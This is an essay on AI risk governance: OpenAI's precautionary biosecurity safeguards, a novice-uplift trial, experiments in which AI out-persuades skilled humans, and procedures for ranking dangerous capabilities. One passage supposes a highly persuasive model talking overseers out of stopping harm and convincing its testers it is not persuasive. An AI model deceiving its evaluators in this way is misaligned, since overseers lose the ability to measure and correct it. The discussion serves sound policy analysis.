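In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High capability for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls this a precaution. The company did not have definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the threshold for High. But its previous models were already close to that threshold, and it thought several small improvements might together have pushed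 the new model over it.

The designation triggered extra safeguards, including refusals of suspicious requests and a system that flags some requests for expert review. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protection. OpenAI soon treated gpt-5-thinking, a version of its next main model, the same way for the same reason.

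The formula supports this decision. L is large because a biological attack could be enormously harmful. C is small because OpenAI still released the product, so the safeguards burdened the company and its customers fairly little. Some biologists presumably had harmless questions refused, which is a real burden, but a far smaller one than withholding the model. Little evidence is therefore needed to justify the safeguards.

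Researchers were already collecting better evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had access only to the internet. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks representing dual-use biology skills. The developers' safety classifiers were off, and the people assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

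The trial's main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This shows no sign of uplift, but with only nine successes the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

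Other results were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more members of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis and added it because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

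A null result from a small trial should change a regulator's mind only a little. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a regulator had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it made no difference. A non-significant result would occur 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if it made no difference. A regulator who learned only that the result was not significant should therefore lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If the regulator had instead thought a tripling and no difference equally likely, the chance of a tripling should fall from 50% to about 22%. By a standard approximation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting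 a doubling.

The trial casts more doubt on expert opinion. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those without. Both figures were too high, and the predicted gap between the groups was wrong. Over the eight weeks, participants using AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped. Regulators often have to rely on experts' impressions of how much a model could help a novice, and these findings suggest that such impressions can be too high.

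OpenAI may still have been right to act in July 2025. It had to decide before the trial's results were available, and a sensible precaution often turns out to have been unnecessary. The trial also measured what average novices did with the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Newer models make fewer errors in relevant work, and people are getting better at using them. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the participants had an easier job than a real attacker would.

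A precaution can also become permanent by default, because no trial will prove that a model gives no dangerous help. A company that acts because it "cannot rule out" a danger should therefore state what evidence would change its mind. Sometimes the evidence comes quickly, as it did with Astra, which OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cyberattack within a month of first suspecting it. For biology, similar evidence would have to come from a larger trial with current models, and the company should state in advance how small the uplift must be before it relaxes its safeguards.

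Safeguards need evidence as well, because r in the formula is as uncertain as p. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the 2025 version for connecting tests to safeguards more clearly, but criticizes it for mostly not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. This gap is serious because a company could set a very cautious threshold for danger and then accept weak evidence that its safeguards work.

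### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI acted on biological risks without definitive evidence, but three months earlier it had removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked. It said the risks of persuasion did not fit its framework's criteria, in particular the definition of severe harm. It also said many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for labelling the origin of AI-generated content. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

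An anonymous AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that terms of service were a reasonable way to handle persuasion, which is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than a weapons attack. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that detects AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but he offered no evidence.

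Miranda Bogen of CDT made the more general criticism that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were approaching them. OpenAI's models had by then reached "medium" on the company's own persuasion scale. Her worry is a good argument for setting the threshold before the evidence comes in, since a company that changes it afterwards may have been influenced by the results.

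The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the only technical ground for removing persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that a company can leave out harms that people can deal with once they start. But a very persuasive model might convince the people who would have to stop the harm not to do so. It could also convince its testers that it wasn't persuasive. If a model could become that persuasive, this would be a good reason to track persuasion early. thezvi doesn't estimate how likely that is, and by OpenAI's measure the models of 2025 were nowhere near that level.

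The EU Code kept manipulation among its four mandatory risks, and Google DeepMind added it to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Both may still agree with OpenAI about the facts. The Code requires companies to assess manipulation, and because assessment burdens them far less than withholding a model, it needs less evidence to justify. Google DeepMind set a threshold for a dangerous level of manipulation that models might reach later. OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework and could also add persuasion back.

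### What the persuasion experiments found

In June 2026, researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published much stronger evidence, which they have since revised and extended. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

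The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and received about eight hours' pay to research them. The table shows how many points each group moved people's attitudes on the 100-point scale, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
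| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

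Speed and volume seem to explain most of AI's advantage. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers then made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was making more false claims.

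The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, between five and ten months after the policy conversations. Among the people who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A small lasting effect from a single conversation is notable, but it is much weaker than OpenAI's top level in 2023, which was the ability to make almost anyone act against their own interests.

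The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes, whereas voters can leave the conversation whenever they want. If a campaign had one such conversation with 10% of an electorate, and the effects were the same, the electorate's average attitude would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points several months later. These points measure attitudes, not percentages of the vote. The initial shift could matter in a close election held the next day. Repeated conversations might have a larger or longer-lasting effect, but nobody has yet tested this on a comparable scale.

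### From persuasion to manipulation

The experiments come close to establishing that current AI can persuade strangers in text conversations better than skilled and well-paid people can. They also seem to weaken the anonymous researcher's point that persuasion is hard to test before release, because a developer could run a smaller version of the same experiment on a new model.

But how far people's opinions moved doesn't show whether anyone manipulated them. On one common view, manipulation means influencing people by bypassing their judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a fear. The AI won mainly by supplying more information, which is also what a good teacher or campaigner does. Most people would call it deception if the claims were false, but they will disagree about true claims that came too fast for anyone to check. Some may object to 37 true claims in a quarter of an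 hour because they think respect for autonomy requires giving people time to reflect, while others may think it is condescending to protect adults from accurate information.

The donation experiment shows how much people's reactions to persuasion depend on its purpose. Few would want to ban a model for persuading people to give a few more pence to children, but a fraudster could use the same ability. Hackenburg and colleagues say that cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with richer rivals, or give more influence to whoever can afford the best models. They also warn that AI companies could bias public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

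This last danger applies to regulators too. A limit on how persuasively a model may argue about immigration or taxes is a limit on political speech, and the officials who enforce it work for a government that has its own positions on both. People who put free expression first will see this as a very serious drawback of regulation and give C a higher value in the formula, while people who fear for democratic self-government will give L a higher value. More experiments of this kind would improve the estimate of what AI can do but would not bring the two sides much closer.

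A government could avoid most of the dispute by requiring political campaigns to disclose when a voter is talking to an AI, or by holding them responsible for false factual claims. Neither rule requires deciding how persuasive a model may be. Disclosure alone may achieve little, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Holding campaigns responsible for accuracy looks more promising because the audience was very bad at spotting false claims, though somebody would still have to decide which political claims are false.

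### Whether measurability favours harms that are easy to test

One objection to OpenAI's measurability test is that it directs attention to the dangers people know how to test for, regardless of how bad they are. The formula supports this objection. Suppose good tests show a 3% chance of a $100 billion harm from one capability. Another capability has the same stakes but no good test, and informed estimates of the chance of harm range from 0% to 20%, with an average of 6%. With the 5% bar, a regulator should act only on the untested capability. A regulator who insisted on measurability would act on neither capability, or only on the tested one.

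A good reply is that guesses are easier to inflate than measurements, since anyone with a cause can supply a frightening number. Even if every estimate is honest, the dangers with the highest estimates will tend to be those that people have overestimated, as the forecasters did in the biology trial. A regulator should therefore treat an average guess of 6% as somewhat lower than 6%. Measurable thresholds also let a company know whether it has complied, and make it harder for an official to punish a company he dislikes. These are reasons to discount untested dangers and to be careful about the penalties attached to them, but not to ignore those dangers.

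Biology and persuasion also show that measurability is not clear-cut. AI models do well on written biology tests, yet the trial found little benefit to novices in a laboratory, so the written tests may not be a good measure of the harm. For persuasion, researchers have directly measured the effect on thousands of people, but they cannot yet measure how a change of opinion leads to severe damage, such as a stolen election or a public that believes nothing. By 2026, the evidence that AI could persuade people was better than the public evidence that it could help a novice in a laboratory. If biology still deserves priority, the main reason is the number of people who could die, not the ease of testing.

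The evidence about a capability also depends on which tests someone has funded. The UK AI Security Institute funded the persuasion experiments, while OpenAI had no threshold for persuasion and did not include it in its Research Categories. If tests are funded only for listed dangers, and a danger must be tested before it is listed, then an unlisted, untested danger will stay that way. OpenAI partly avoids this problem with nuclear weapons, which it prioritizes in its research because the harm could be so severe, even though it cannot fully study them. The same reasoning would have supported making persuasion at least a research category in 2025.

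thezvi has a wider objection, which is that defending only against threats one can describe in detail will fail. OpenAI had a process in 2023 for identifying "unknown unknowns", and he regrets that the 2025 version dropped it as a separate concern. No regulator can set a capability threshold for a danger that nobody has thought of. It can still require developers to report incidents and monitor how their models behave, and it can pay people to look for new problems.

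How well a danger can be measured is therefore a better guide to what kind of duty to impose than to whether to regulate it at all. If good tests exist, a regulator can set a threshold and attach safeguards to it. Otherwise, it can require companies to study the danger, share data with outside researchers and report signs of harm, with a date for reviewing whether a threshold has become possible. The next studies of persuasion should test the effects of repeated conversations and of models that people already know and trust.

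## Who should decide, and what open ethical debate can settle

Whoever decides which dangers get thresholds and which only get further study also decides, at least implicitly, how much a death or a lost right counts. AI companies now make many of these decisions and governments make some. The possible decision-makers differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, and whether other people have good reason to accept their authority.

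### Companies, agencies and legislatures

Developers know the most about their own models because they test them and can watch how customers use them. But Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have the intelligence on malicious groups and society's weak points, so neither side can estimate the risk well on its own.

The companies' conflict of interest is a bigger problem than the gaps in their knowledge. A developer that releases a model collects the revenue, while most of the people whom a biological attack would kill are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a release that raises the risk of someone acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%. A company that goes ahead has accepted that risk on everyone's behalf. It also has a strong incentive to call the risk acceptable, however large it turns out to be. Koessler and colleagues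 conclude that regulators generally have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limits.

A government agency can combine both kinds of information if the law makes developers share theirs. It can also hire specialists, and it can revise its rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis of American law, shows why speed matters. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines kept passing the limit, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls achieved very little.

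But agency officials are not elected, and they have conflicts of interest too. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulators who depend on companies for technical expertise may come to favour the industry, and that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to restrict AI development. An agency that reports to a president is badly placed to decide whether mass surveillance is a dangerous capability, because the president's security services may want to use it.

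Legislators have the strongest claim to decide what counts as a harm, because voters can remove them. But they know less about the technology, and companies lobby them too. In 2024, California's legislators debated SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models. One version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as those models did in 2024. Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation. The legislators then dropped the performance test and exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. If it had become law, the exemption could have come to cover dangerous models as computing became cheaper, and only a new statute could have changed it.

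The European Commission instead appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to draft the EU Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, but developers also had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants mostly had four large online sessions in which few could speak. Developers had some claim to more access because they know the technology and would have to follow the Code. But the drafters never put the text to a formal vote, and they had to agree not to reveal details of the process before July 2030 without permission. Someone who objects to their treatment of discrimination can read the official reason but cannot find out how they weighed the arguments.

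### A list that an agency can revise

Anderljung and colleagues suggest a way to combine an agency's knowledge with a legislature's authority. An expert regulator would keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as technology and society changed. The legislature would describe the factors the regulator must consider, such as how much additional harm a capability could cause and how likely that harm is. The regulator might use a scale like the one in the UK's National Risk Register, the British government's assessment of major emergencies. The main purpose of the factors is to prevent "regulatory creep", in which a regulator gradually defines danger more and more broadly.

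Anderljung and colleagues accept that the estimates would be very difficult and contentious. The wording of the factors would also limit which capabilities the regulator could list, before anyone made an estimate. If the only factor were "severe risk to public safety", which is one that Anderljung and colleagues propose, the regulator could probably never list a capability on the grounds that it led to discrimination, however strong the evidence. Legislators who want discrimination or lost privacy to count would have to add rights to the factors. Legislators should make that decision, because it is about which harms matter, and a virologist has no more expertise on that than anyone else.

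Critics of giving agencies this power worry that officials will extend it far beyond what legislators intended, or will lack the knowledge to use it well. LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), which a legal research institute wrote for a California working group, recommend regular reviews, fixed procedures, proper resources and limits on the changes an agency could make. For example, a law might let the regulator add any capability that could cause deaths or serious violations of rights, but not one that merely lets people produce offensive jokes.

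In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* complicates this plan. It ended the rule that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) concludes that Congress can no longer leave such definitions to agencies. That seems too strong, because an agency can still define a term if Congress explicitly tells it to, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

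A dispute about electric motors shows the difference. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but had not explicitly told it to decide what counted as small. In 2010, the department included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not "small". The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today, a court would probably decide for itself which reading fit the statute better. A law that expressly let an agency define and update a list of dangerous capabilities would avoid most of this problem.

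Congress could also delegate too much. LawAI notes that a court might treat the definition of frontier AI as a "major question", which an agency can decide only with clear authorisation from Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch has proposed a stricter rule, under which Congress would have to make all the relevant policy decisions and agencies would only fill in the details. Courts might uphold a revisable list even under that rule if Congress stated clearly which harms count and how serious they must be.

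Existing laws do only part of this. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, whereas California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. Under the text reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Both provisions seem mainly to concern which models the rules cover, so neither would by itself add surveillance to California's list of dangers.

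Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that any regulator could keep such criteria up to date. It proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier models, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Regulators would then not need a perfect definition of a dangerous model, but their inspectors would still have to decide what to examine first at a company such as OpenAI.

### What the public worries about

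Legislators who wanted to follow public opinion would find little evidence of how people rank dangerous capabilities. Most recent polls measure how people feel about AI or whether they want it regulated. The closest thing to a ranking may be Hoes and Gilardi's finding that Americans judged immediate harms more likely than existential ones and about equally serious. That is some reason not to neglect either kind of harm, but a regulator could not use it to decide whether to start with cyberattacks or biased recruitment.

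Findings also conflict on how AI compares with other political issues. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries (GZERO Media, 2026). But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites research in which people broadly favoured strong AI regulation yet ranked AI low against other issues. The difference may come from the wording, since a question about the next five years invites people to think about things that do not affect them yet. Concern may also have grown.

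American voters seem willing to accept some drawbacks in exchange for AI safety. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) presents a survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026 with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. On most policy questions, respondents chose between two options, each shown with the strongest objection to it. The institute reports that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question suggested that the United States might lose its lead in AI to China.

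These polls have the strength of making people consider a drawback. But a forced choice also produces answers from people who have never thought about the subject. The AI Policy Institute's respondents came from panels that people choose to join, and its margin of error does not account for any resulting bias. More importantly, one voter might take "safety" to mean protection from a pandemic, while another might take it to mean protection from fraud.

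The public also worries about harms that are not on the official lists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. Among those with jobs, 41% were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, including 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans. None of the main laws or company frameworks treats the ability to replace workers as a dangerous capability in itself. There may be good reasons for that, since unemployment insurance and tax policy are probably better tools than a limit on what a model can do, but legislators should explain those reasons to the people who are worried.

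Other surveys show mixed feelings about AI, which a regulator cannot turn into a list of priorities. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". In international figures for 2025 from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% of respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said the products made them nervous.

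Public trust in experts also matters if an agency maintains the list. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. They found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. A list that comes only from scientists may therefore lose support from one party's voters, even if voters in both parties would have accepted its contents.

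A panel of randomly chosen citizens could provide better evidence. The members would hear the same facts, question experts who disagree, and then choose between specific uses of the same budget, such as 10 more biologists to test models or 20 more auditors to check recruitment software. There is a precedent for asking the public about acceptable risk, since Koessler and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators held a consultation on their safety goals in the early 1980s. The panel's choices would still depend on who chose its experts and wrote its questions, so the organisers should publish both.

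### Why state the value choices openly

Anyone who sets a limit on risk has to decide what a human life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues admit that these questions are hard for one person and harder for a whole society. But companies already answer them, mostly without saying so, whenever they release a model or hold one back. If nobody discusses the questions, the companies' answers stay in force and outsiders have nothing specific to challenge.

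When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission assigned a value to children's lives, people could dispute the figure, and the agency later withdrew it. OpenAI has never stated the value of a life implied by its definition of severe harm, so it can disown any figure a critic calculates.

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that any system of AI governance contains value judgements, partly because policymakers have to act on uncertain evidence. He wants constructive debate that gradually leads to widely held principles, though he doesn't expect one set of values to suit everybody. He also thinks good governance needs solid estimates of how much a model helps both malicious and well-meaning people, as well as critical research into the values of the people a rule affects. Better testing can improve the estimates, but it can't replace that research.

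Kembery also suggests a rule for acting under uncertainty: move quickly where actions are reversible, and slow down or pause where harm may be irreversible. The rule is sensible in many cases, but it is not neutral, because delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug that AI could have helped discover. If a regulator states the rule openly, patients can argue that it should count these deaths too. Otherwise, they may never learn why a model was delayed.

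A value premise is explicit enough only if rejecting it could change a decision. "Safety comes first" is useless for setting priorities because almost everyone can accept it and still disagree about which capability to regulate. Officials nevertheless have a reason to be vague. A minister who says that preventing one death is worth $14 million can expect an unpleasant headline that "safety comes first" probably would not attract.

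### A procedure for ranking dangers

A regulator could put these ideas into practice in six steps:

1. State the value premises before the test results arrive.
2. Rank the capabilities under each of the main ethical views, using the same factual estimates every time.
3. Act first where the rankings agree.
4. For the remaining capabilities, find the premise that changes the order.
5. Debate that premise in public.
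6. Publish the decision, the reasons for it and a date for reviewing it.

The order of the first two steps matters because anyone who already knows the results can choose premises that lead to the ones they want. Some premises are easy to miss. For example, a regulator asking how much risk a new model adds has to decide whether to count similar models from other companies as part of the existing risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also take account of the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

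The regulator also has to choose which ethical views to include. Cost-benefit analysis, concern for future generations, the duty to avoid irreversible loss and respect for rights are obvious candidates, but someone will think another is missing, so the regulator should invite suggestions before it starts. It should not count the views like votes, because four versions of utilitarianism would then outweigh one theory of rights.

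In the fourth step, the regulator changes one assumption at a time and sees whether the order changes. If the assumption is factual, such as the chance of an attack, the regulator should then get better evidence. Public debate is for the assumptions that evidence cannot settle. The review date should apply to these too because, as Kembery cautions, values that made sense with one technology may not suit another. The norm of freely sharing research, for example, developed when most research could not help someone build a weapon.

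### Trying it on three capabilities

In the invented example from the comparison of harms, capability A could help with a biological attack, B could help with a costly cyberattack, and C leads to discrimination in hiring.

A ranks ahead of B on most of the views. A causes about seven times as much expected harm when lives are valued at the official American figure. People who care most about future generations or irreversible loss would probably also put A first, because a society can recover from a $50 billion loss more easily than from a deadly pandemic. So would most people who care about rights, since A threatens lives while B mainly threatens money.

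The exception is a view that compares each person's risk in advance. If B's losses fell on one million people, each would have a 20% chance of losing $50,000. On this view, each of them might have a stronger complaint than someone with a tiny chance of dying in the attack. The regulator could still assign its testers to A before B, but would record this objection. A low enough chance of a biological attack would put B first, so the regulator should also keep checking its estimate of that chance, which further ethical debate would not improve.

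C's rank depends on how bad it is to be rejected for a job because of one's ethnicity. On the earlier figures, C ranks above A if each rejection is worse than losing about $7,000. The participants only have to decide whether it is worse than that, without agreeing on an exact price. People who refuse to put a price on discrimination can side with those who choose a high one.

The question may be easier to answer with a specific budget. Suppose a regulator has another $10 million, which could prevent either 1% of the expected deaths from A or 10% of the rejections from C. Spending it on A would save 50 lives on average, worth $705 million at the official value. Spending it on C would prevent one million rejections, which is better if preventing a rejection is worth more than $705. Many people who think biological weapons are the greater danger would accept that.

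If the money could prevent only 1% of the rejections, the figure would return to about $7,000 and the disagreement would resume. It is therefore worth measuring how well hiring audits work before debating the price of a rejection at length. The ban on discrimination would still apply in the meantime.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

A rival proposal is to avoid the ethical debate as far as possible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the idea in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), which observes that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case. For instance, some people may support a law protecting an endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because the species might provide a medicine. They can pass the law without settling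 which reason is right.

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that people who focus on AI's near-term harms and people who focus on its long-term dangers could cooperate on policies that both groups support. Incident reporting is a good candidate because it can expose both kinds of harm.

This approach can let legislators act sooner, because they don't first have to agree about the moral status of future generations. It also means nobody has to give up a deep conviction or watch colleagues vote it down. When a measure serves several purposes and diverts few resources from other work, asking everyone to agree on a reason for it would probably do more harm than good.

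Agreeing on a policy while setting aside the reasons for it works much less well when people have to set priorities. Everybody might agree that outsiders should test models before release, but if they have agreed not to discuss why, the testers won't know whether to begin with pathogens or discrimination. They will then probably begin with whatever they already know how to test. Unexpected cases cause similar trouble. If a government wants to use an approved model to monitor protesters, people who supported testing for different reasons will disagree about whether the testers should have checked for that use.

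In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) also try to avoid the quarrel. They call the choice between near-term harms and existential risks a "false dichotomy" and think governments can resolve it by making different institutions responsible for different harms. They distinguish risks from a system's own capabilities, such as a biased program for bail decisions, from risks that arise when the system interacts with society, such as judges relying on the program so heavily that people lose faith in the courts. These two problems do seem to call for different specialists.

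Separate institutions would prevent many pointless arguments, but they would still compete for money, as they would under Kasirzadeh's similar plan. A finance ministry that gave a biosecurity agency $90 million and an equality regulator $10 million would be making a judgement about priorities, even if it didn't call the choice philosophical.

The six-step procedure and Sunstein's approach are therefore more compatible than they look. The third step, acting where the rankings agree, is close to what he recommends, since it does not matter if people reach the same ranking for different reasons. Debate is needed only where the rankings differ. When the regulator publishes its reasons, it can list each group's separately instead of inventing a common one. This may lose a few supporters who would have accepted a measure but dislike some of the others who support it, but letting everyone see what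 the agreement covers seems worth that loss.

### Delay, capture and false precision

Critics can reasonably say that the procedure would take too long. In the United States, an agency that wants to change a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years. White House review of an important rule typically adds several more months. If A's 0.5% chance of causing an attack were an annual figure, a six-month delay in regulating A would lead to about 2,500 deaths on average, assuming regulation could have prevented the attack.

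The regulator does not have to finish the debate before it acts. It can start on A as soon as most of the rankings agree, and debate C later. Congress can also set deadlines or let an agency skip some usual steps. In October 2023, for example, the US Commerce Department waived the normal 30-day waiting period for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. But an agency that skips public comment loses the criticism that an open process is supposed to attract. An emergency rule should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the agency has considered objections by then.

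Organised interests could also dominate the debate. A large developer can send lawyers to every meeting, and a well-funded campaign group can produce hundreds of similar comments. A job applicant may not even know that a model rejected them. Anderljung and colleagues recommend detailed consultation with academics and civil society before any of their proposals take effect, and institutions that limit private influence. Kembery would make a particular effort to include people who have no internet access or cannot write code. Governments could also pay ordinary participants for their time.

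None of this would eliminate the influence of money, but private decisions are even easier to influence because outsiders do not know what to object to. Suppose a company persuades a regulator to assume that discrimination costs each victim only $500. If the regulator has to publish that figure, a journalist or a rival party can ask where it came from. But if officials privately decide not to test for discrimination, the public may never learn of that assumption.

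Companies can also influence the factual estimates. Koessler and colleagues worry that risk limits will encourage developers to produce artificially low figures that look scientific. They suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release, so that no one assessor controls the result. This makes cheating harder but can magnify honest mistakes, because the estimates are multiplied together. If each of five estimates is 50% too high, the combined estimate will be about 7.6 times the correct figure (1.5^5).

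That kind of error makes some people suspicious of the whole exercise, because a ranking with dollar figures can look far more certain than it is. The regulator should publish ranges and check whether the ranking changes within them. For example, A ranks above B at any value of a life above $2 million, so people who prefer $10 million and people who prefer $20 million would rank the two the same way. If the ranking changes within the range, the regulator should conclude that the numbers cannot settle it. If some people object to putting a price on a right, the regulator should record their objection in words.

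### Disagreement that survives debate

People have long disagreed about whether we owe anything to those who may never be born, and hearing each other's arguments in a public consultation is unlikely to settle the question. Legislators can still vote, but voting does not always produce a clear ranking. Suppose a third of them rank three capabilities A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, so the winner may depend on which pair they vote on first. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the 18th century.

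Debate can help here even if nobody changes their mind about the underlying values. Suppose the legislators accept the same facts and the official value of a life, and disagree only about what dollar value to put on the harm of a discriminatory rejection. Those who put it below $1,000 will rank the capabilities A, B, C. Those who put it between $1,000 and about $7,000 will rank them A, C, B, and those who put it higher will rank them C, A, B. The votes can no longer go in a circle, because everyone prefers A to B, and anyone who prefers B to C also prefers A to C. This is part of why it is useful to search for a single disagreement of this kind in the fourth step of the procedure. If legislators also disagree about future generations or the chance of an attack, the votes can go in a circle again.

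A majority vote is also a poor way to settle some questions about rights. If most voters belong to groups that a hiring model favours, they may treat discrimination against everyone else as a low priority. Courts and constitutional protections exist partly to prevent that. On other questions, the losing side can fairly expect to be told which premise decided the matter and when it can challenge the result.

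Open debate can solve only part of the prioritisation problem. It can help people see that they agree more than they thought, and it makes hidden assumptions easier to challenge. Regulators would still need trained virologists to estimate how likely a biological attack is, and a way to make developers comply with the outcome.

The last of these limits may grow. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. If that continues, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $100,000 in five years, and many more people in countries that took no part in the debate could build one. Agreement on priorities would still help a government decide which defences to pay for, but it would do much less to control who has the capability.
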